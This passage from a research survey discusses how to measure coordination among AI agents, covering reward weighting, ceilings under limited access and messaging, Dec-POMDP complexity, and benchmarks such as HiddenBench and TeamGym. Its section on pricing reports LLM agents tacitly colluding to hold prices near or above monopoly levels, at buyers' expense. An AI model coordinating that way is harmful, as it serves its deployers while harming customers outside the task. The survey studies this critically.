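Dᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's payoff. In a setting modelled on a joint venture between Sony and Samsung, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64. If the two possible outcomes are (4, 1) and (1, 3), with Sony's payoff first, Samsung clearly prefers the second under private rewards, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Under integrated rewards, leaving out the extra term, Samsung gets 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.56 from the first outcome and 3 + 0.64 × 1 = 3.64 from the second, so it only slightly prefers the second.

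Pant and Yu compared methods that train each agent independently with methods that use central information during training. In 11 of the 20 settings, switching from private to integrated rewards changed which type of method performed better. Their text and tables contradict each other about which type performed better under which reward, so the number of changes is more useful than their direction.

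Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the top methods often had similar scores. When Pant and Yu grouped the settings by type and used integrated rewards, the best method of each of the two kinds differed from the other by about 3 to 12 percent, and one of the four differences was too small to rule out chance.

Changing the reward changes what agents learn to pursue. If the comparison scores agents by the same reward they trained on, as the paper's description suggests, changing the reward also changes what counts as success. To separate these effects, researchers could train agents on each of the three rewards and then score every agent the same way, for example by private payoffs. If the ranking still changed with the training reward, that would show that the reward had altered the agents' behaviour.

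### When good coordination harms others

All of these measures cover only the agents that someone has chosen to include. Studies of pricing programs show why this matters. Economists worry that programs that set prices for competing shops could learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. To measure this, they use a profit-gain index, which *Market Signal Injection* (2026) defines as

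Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

Here π̄ is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds, πᴺ is their profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is what they would earn if one monopolist set all the prices. The index is 0 for ordinary competition and 1 for perfect collusion. It has the same form as the formula for the two cars' collective capability, with profits in place of payoffs.

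*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives figures for a market with two firms. Each firm earns 44.6 at the Nash price of 1.47 and 67.5 at the monopoly price of 1.93. If pricing agents earn 60 each, the index is (60 − 44.6)/(67.5 − 44.6), or about 0.67. By the standard of the delegation games, these agents have achieved about two thirds of the available improvement. The calculation leaves out their customers, who pay more. Perfect collusion would raise the two firms' combined profit by 45.8, so if customers lose more than that, a total that includes them would rank agents that collude perfectly below agents that charge the Nash price.

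*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) ran markets in which copies of one language model set the prices for competing firms. In all 20 markets where Claude set the prices, profits were substantially above the Nash level. These markets settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of them stayed near the monopoly level. This is excellent coordination among sellers, but it leaves buyers almost as badly off as they would be under a profit-seeking monopolist.

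The GPT markets were worse for buyers and usually no better for the firms. Their average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price, but the firms earned substantially more than the Nash profit in only 6 of the 20 markets. The agents' plans contained a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices but no profit calculation, so the whole market followed whichever firm had moved last.

Some studies calculate the index from prices instead of profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, uses the average price, the Nash price and the monopoly price in the same formula. The two versions agree at 0 and 1 but can diverge when prices rise above the monopoly level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four markets run by Gemini stayed at a price of 3.00 only because the agents happened to start there, and each firm earned less than half of the Nash profit. These markets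 would score above 1, the value for perfect collusion, on the price version but below 0 on the profit version.

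## Comparing agents that see and do different things

Two agents with the same goal may have different means of reaching it. One may have a camera, an arm or permission to send messages that the other lacks. A team's score then depends partly on access, meaning what its members can see, say and do. To separate access from coordination, a researcher needs to know the ceiling, the best score any joint policy could reach with the same access.

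### A coin that only one agent sees

Suppose a fair coin lands where agent A can see it and agent B can't. Both must name the side that came up, at the same moment and without communicating. The team scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. B is right half the time whatever it does, and the team scores only when B is right, so it can't average more than 0.5. It averages 0.5 if A names the side it sees and B always says heads, but also if both always say heads, so A's view of the coin doesn't raise the team's best possible average.

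If both agents could see the coin, the ceiling would be 1. A team that scores 0.5 therefore reaches the lower ceiling but only half of the higher one. The agents should be judged against the lower ceiling, while the higher one helps a designer decide whether to give B a camera.

Now A can send B one bit, a 0 or a 1, before they answer. If they share a convention, such as 1 for heads, they are right every time. Without a convention, the bit is like the lamp in Cat and Dog. B reads it correctly only half the time, so they do no better than without it.

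| What the agents have | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| No channel | 0.5 |
| One-bit channel, no shared convention | 0.5 |
| One-bit channel with 10 percent errors, shared convention | 0.9 |
| One-bit channel without errors, shared convention | 1 |
| A view of the coin for both | 1 |

The channel alone adds nothing to the score, but a convention for using it adds 0.5. The fair maximum for a team with a channel is therefore 1 if its members had a chance to agree on a convention, and 0.5 otherwise.

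With both ceilings, a researcher can divide a team's total loss into two parts:

full-information ceiling − score = (full-information ceiling − ceiling with actual access) + (ceiling with actual access − score).

If a team without a channel scores 0.4, it loses 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from missing access and 0.1 from the agents' own failings. The loss in the split-map mazes described earlier is divided in a similar way, but with a model's actual scores instead of ceilings.

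### What a message can carry

The ceiling also depends on what agents may put in their messages. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the team must predict whether the order and the delivery match. If each agent reports only its own estimate of the chance of a match, both report 50 percent whatever they have seen. The team can answer with certainty if the agents report the connector types instead.

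Chu and Shen measure predictions by log loss, a penalty of −ln p when the forecast gave probability p to what actually happened. The lowest possible average penalty is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y. The unavoidable cost of sending probabilities instead of facts is therefore

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where S is what everyone knows, P is the agents' exact probability reports and U is all their private evidence. For the connectors, Δ = ln 2 − 0, or about 0.69.

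They tested this on tasks small enough to solve exactly. In a harder version of the connector task, which adds capacity and temperature requirements, each of the three models tested got 44 of 60 cases right when a formula combined their probability reports. When the agents' messages contained the specifications, each model got all 60 right. Two of the models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their losses came entirely from the message format. In nine settings of another task, Qwen3.5-27B's loss from sending probabilities was within 0.02 of the calculated Δ.

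Agents can also fail when the channel can carry all the information they need. In a lookup task, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. With only 64 tokens for messages, the team got 74 of 100 cases right when the table holder had to send entries without knowing the question, and all 100 when the other agent asked first. A more compact code removed the advantage of asking first for tables of up to 64 entries. In this code, a table of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B still misread it in 3 of 25 cases. It made no errors with eight times as much room to reason, so the three failures were not due to missing information. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, often failed earlier, leaving the question out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

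### Why the ceiling is rarely known

Finding the ceiling of a larger task means searching through joint policies, and their number grows fast. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at every step and receive one of two observations between steps. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories of observations. A policy picks an action for each history, so each agent has 2⁷ = 128 policies, which makes 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 histories and about 2 billion policies, which makes more than 4 × 10¹⁸ joint policies.

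Clever algorithms can avoid checking every joint policy, but none can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This follows from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), which proved that finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. With a single agent that sees the full state, the same problem takes only polynomial time.

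The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an enormous grid can be covered with tiles so that all neighbours match. In the game, each agent sees one randomly chosen position and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't match for neighbouring positions. Neither knows which position the other sees, so they can be sure not to lose a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding their best joint policy therefore solves the puzzle.

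This result applies to the worst case. Tessera and colleagues point out in their audit of 37 scenarios that a particular benchmark may be much easier, and the coin game certainly is.

When researchers can't calculate the ceiling, they can sometimes find limits on it. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, proved that several simpler problems, in which the agents know more than they really do, never have a lower ceiling than the original. Suppose that A's view of the coin is right only 80 percent of the time, and there is no channel:

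| What the calculation assumes | Best score |
|---|---|
| Each agent has only its own observations | 0.5 |
| Agents learn each other's observations one step late | 0.5 |
| Agents share all observations at once | 0.8 |
| Both agents see the true state | 1 |

The last assumption makes the calculation easiest but gives the loosest limit. The second assumption gives the exact limit here only because the agents have to answer immediately. If they could answer one step later, it would give a limit of 0.8, while the true limit would still be 0.5.

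"Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) estimates the best possible team score from below and above. It searches for good policies in which each agent uses only its recent observations, and it calculates an upper limit by assuming that the agents periodically learn the true state. On a standard box-pushing problem with up to 100 steps, the policies came within 1 percent of the limit. If a policy earns 99 and the limit is 100, a team that earns 80 has reached between 80 and 81 percent of the best possible score. However, these methods need a complete mathematical model of the task, which researchers rarely have when agents work with documents or ordinary language.

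### What stands in for the ceiling

Most benchmarks have to use a reference score instead of the ceiling. Tessera and colleagues used three kinds of reference for ALEM, their survival world, and each is biased in a different way.

Trained agents show that a score is achievable, but the highest possible score may be far higher, so comparing a team with them can make the team look better than it is. After a billion training steps, ALEM's trained agents earned none of the reward for joint construction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7 percent of it. The comparison can also make a new team look worse than it is, because agents that trained together share conventions that the new team hasn't had time to develop.

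A script with full access can set a ceiling that is too high or too low. ALEM's script read the entire map, controlled all three players and simulated their next moves before choosing. Its designers also adjusted it on the evaluation worlds. These advantages should make its score too high for a fair ceiling, yet it scored just below Gemini's teams on Hard.

For the human reference on Hard, three of the researchers played a single session. They had read the same rules as the language models and could talk freely. They also shared a keyboard, so they could presumably see each other's screens. These conditions favoured them, but they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 possible steps with everyone still alive, and would probably have scored more if they had continued.

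*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard et al., 2026) uses one ideal worker as the reference. It trains agents on a long series of Overcooked kitchens and divides the number of soups they deliver by the number one agent could deliver with the fastest possible routine. The researchers interpret scores above 1 as effective cooperation. But two cooks who each make soup in their own corner could score close to 2 without adjusting to each other. The reference is also awkward in the hardest kitchens, where walls often prevent one agent from cooking alone.

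### Separate facts, one decision

Researchers usually compare a team of language models with a single model that has all the team's facts. The best-known experiments use hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. Each member of a group gets the shared facts, plus some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and only the combined facts point to the right one.

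*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents don't know that their information differs.

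The agents can talk for several rounds, and each private fact fits into a sentence, so a team could do as well as a single agent with all the facts. That isn't possible in the coin game without a channel. Across 15 models, however, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 percent in groups and 98.1 percent with full information. In the evacuation task, which has three options, a random choice would be right a third of the time. Groups can do worse than chance because the shared facts mislead them.

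Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse in groups. Groups of people reached 64 percent of their full-information score, compared with 32 percent for groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

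The way researchers select tasks can enlarge such gaps. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the HiddenBench tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts, and at most 20 percent of the time with partial facts and no discussion. This ensures that the private facts matter, but it also favours tasks on which the fully informed agents happened to do well. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) similarly keeps 697 of 1,500 tasks, those that group members can solve only by pooling facts.

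To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents hadn't shared what they knew. Merely asking agents to share everything helped much less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 46.7 percent in a test on three tasks.

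*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports nearly the opposite problem. In its 1,620 experiments, agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine what they had gathered. The two findings are compatible if combining facts was harder in *Silo-Bench*, but they give reason not to treat either failure as typical of all language models.

### Real documents and managed discussions

HiddenBench's facts are short and ready to use. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each task, they identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right decision. They compared three conditions across eight models and 12 collections of documents. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower when a team had to pool the facts than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find their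 facts in the source documents.

The second drop reflects reading ability as well as coordination. A single model might also miss a payment buried in a long tax document, so the fair comparison is with one model that receives all the documents. The size of the first drop depends on the rules for communication. When Park and colleagues raised the message limit for GPT-5.5 agents from 32 to 128 tokens on two sets of legal tasks, success rose from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Limited access to information therefore caused some of the loss at 32 tokens, though agents that wrote more concisely might have avoided part of that loss.

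More access to information can also lower a real team's score. In a set of tax problems, some team members held none of the necessary facts. When these members received source documents, the team's success rate fell from 69.7 to 22.5 percent. Park and colleagues then removed those members' messages and had a model make the final decision again, which brought the rate back to 68.9 percent. Extra information can never lower the best possible score, because an ideal team could ignore the useless messages.

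For the same reason, the score of one fully informed model isn't an upper limit on a team's score. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that manages the discussion in hidden-profile tasks. In each round, the program chooses who speaks and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer. When it followed fixed rules, teams beat fully informed agents on 11 of 12 models. On average, the teams were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the fully informed agents.

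This doesn't show that splitting up facts helps. The fully informed agents voted without discussion, while the managed teams had several rounds to think and a program that tried alternative messages. The managed teams' scores are also all multiples of 1/45, although HiddenBench has 65 tasks, so the two conditions may not cover the same tasks. A better reference would be fully informed agents with the same managed discussion.

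### Agents with different actions

Differences in what agents can do raise similar problems. If only one of two robots has an arm, the pair, however well it coordinates, can't carry as many boxes as two robots with arms could. It is also harder to measure how the robots divide their work.

Tomilin and colleagues note that two pairs of cooks can deliver the same number of soups even if one cook does all the work in one pair and the cooks share it in the other. One way to measure such differences in role is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the frequencies with which two agents take each action, and M is the average of P and Q, it is

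JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two agents' action frequencies is 0 bits if the frequencies are identical and 1 bit if the agents have no actions in common. Suppose one cook spends 80 percent of its actions on fetching onions and 20 percent on delivering soup, and the other does the reverse. The average of their frequencies is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each cook's own entropy is 0.72 bits, so the divergence is the difference, 0.28 bits.

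The formula needs a common list of actions. If one robot can only drive and lift while the other can only search and send messages, the divergence is 1 bit even if they never work together. Researchers can instead compare results that either agent could bring about, such as onions delivered to the pot. But if a wall kept one cook away from the onions, the score would still be high even though neither cook had decided to specialise. Averages can also hide specialisation. If two cooks each do one job for half the game and then swap, their overall frequencies are the same and the divergence is 0.

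Babu and colleagues use the same divergence to measure disagreement by comparing the probabilities that agents give to each possible answer. The divergence is easier to interpret in this case because all the agents choose from the same list of answers.

### One task, several interfaces

Agents can also receive the same task in different forms. ALEM has image, numerical and text versions. The language models read text, see a record of their last eight observations and actions, keep private notes and write messages in ordinary language. The trained agents choose from a fixed set of messages. On Hard, Gemini's teams and the agents trained for a billion steps earned almost the same coordination reward, but this doesn't show that they were equally good at coordinating, because a change of interface might help one group more than the other. The source documents in *TeamGym* and the compact code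 in the lookup task show how much the form of the same information can matter.

One check is to have a single agent control the whole team through each interface. If the agent's score changes as much as the team's does, the interface probably explains the difference. This works only if the same agent can use both interfaces, which rules out many comparisons between language models and specially trained agents.

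### Coordination or access?

Suppose team X plays the coin game without a channel and scores 0.5, while team Y has a one-bit channel and scores 0.8. Y has the higher score, but X is at its ceiling and Y is 0.2 below its own. Y's lead is therefore due to its better access. It still doesn't follow that X coordinates better, because X's task left it almost nothing to coordinate. To compare the agents, a researcher has to test both teams under both conditions:

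| | No channel | One-bit channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Team X** | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| **Team Y** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Both teams have equal access in the second column, so the 0.15 difference between them comes from the agents. The difference within each row is how much that team gains from the channel.

Chu and Shen used a design of this kind to find out why asking first helps in the lookup task. They compared messages sent with and without a question first, both when the table holder could see the question from the start (public) and when it couldn't (private). With 64 tokens, asking first reduced the average log loss by 0.48 more when the question was private (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.55). If asking had helped only by giving the models an extra turn, the reduction should have been about the same in both cases.

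Even with equal access, the 0.15 difference between X and Y may reflect individual skill, so the researcher still needs to test each agent alone. For example, Y's first agent might misread the coin on 20 percent of throws and send the wrong result through a code that both agents follow perfectly.
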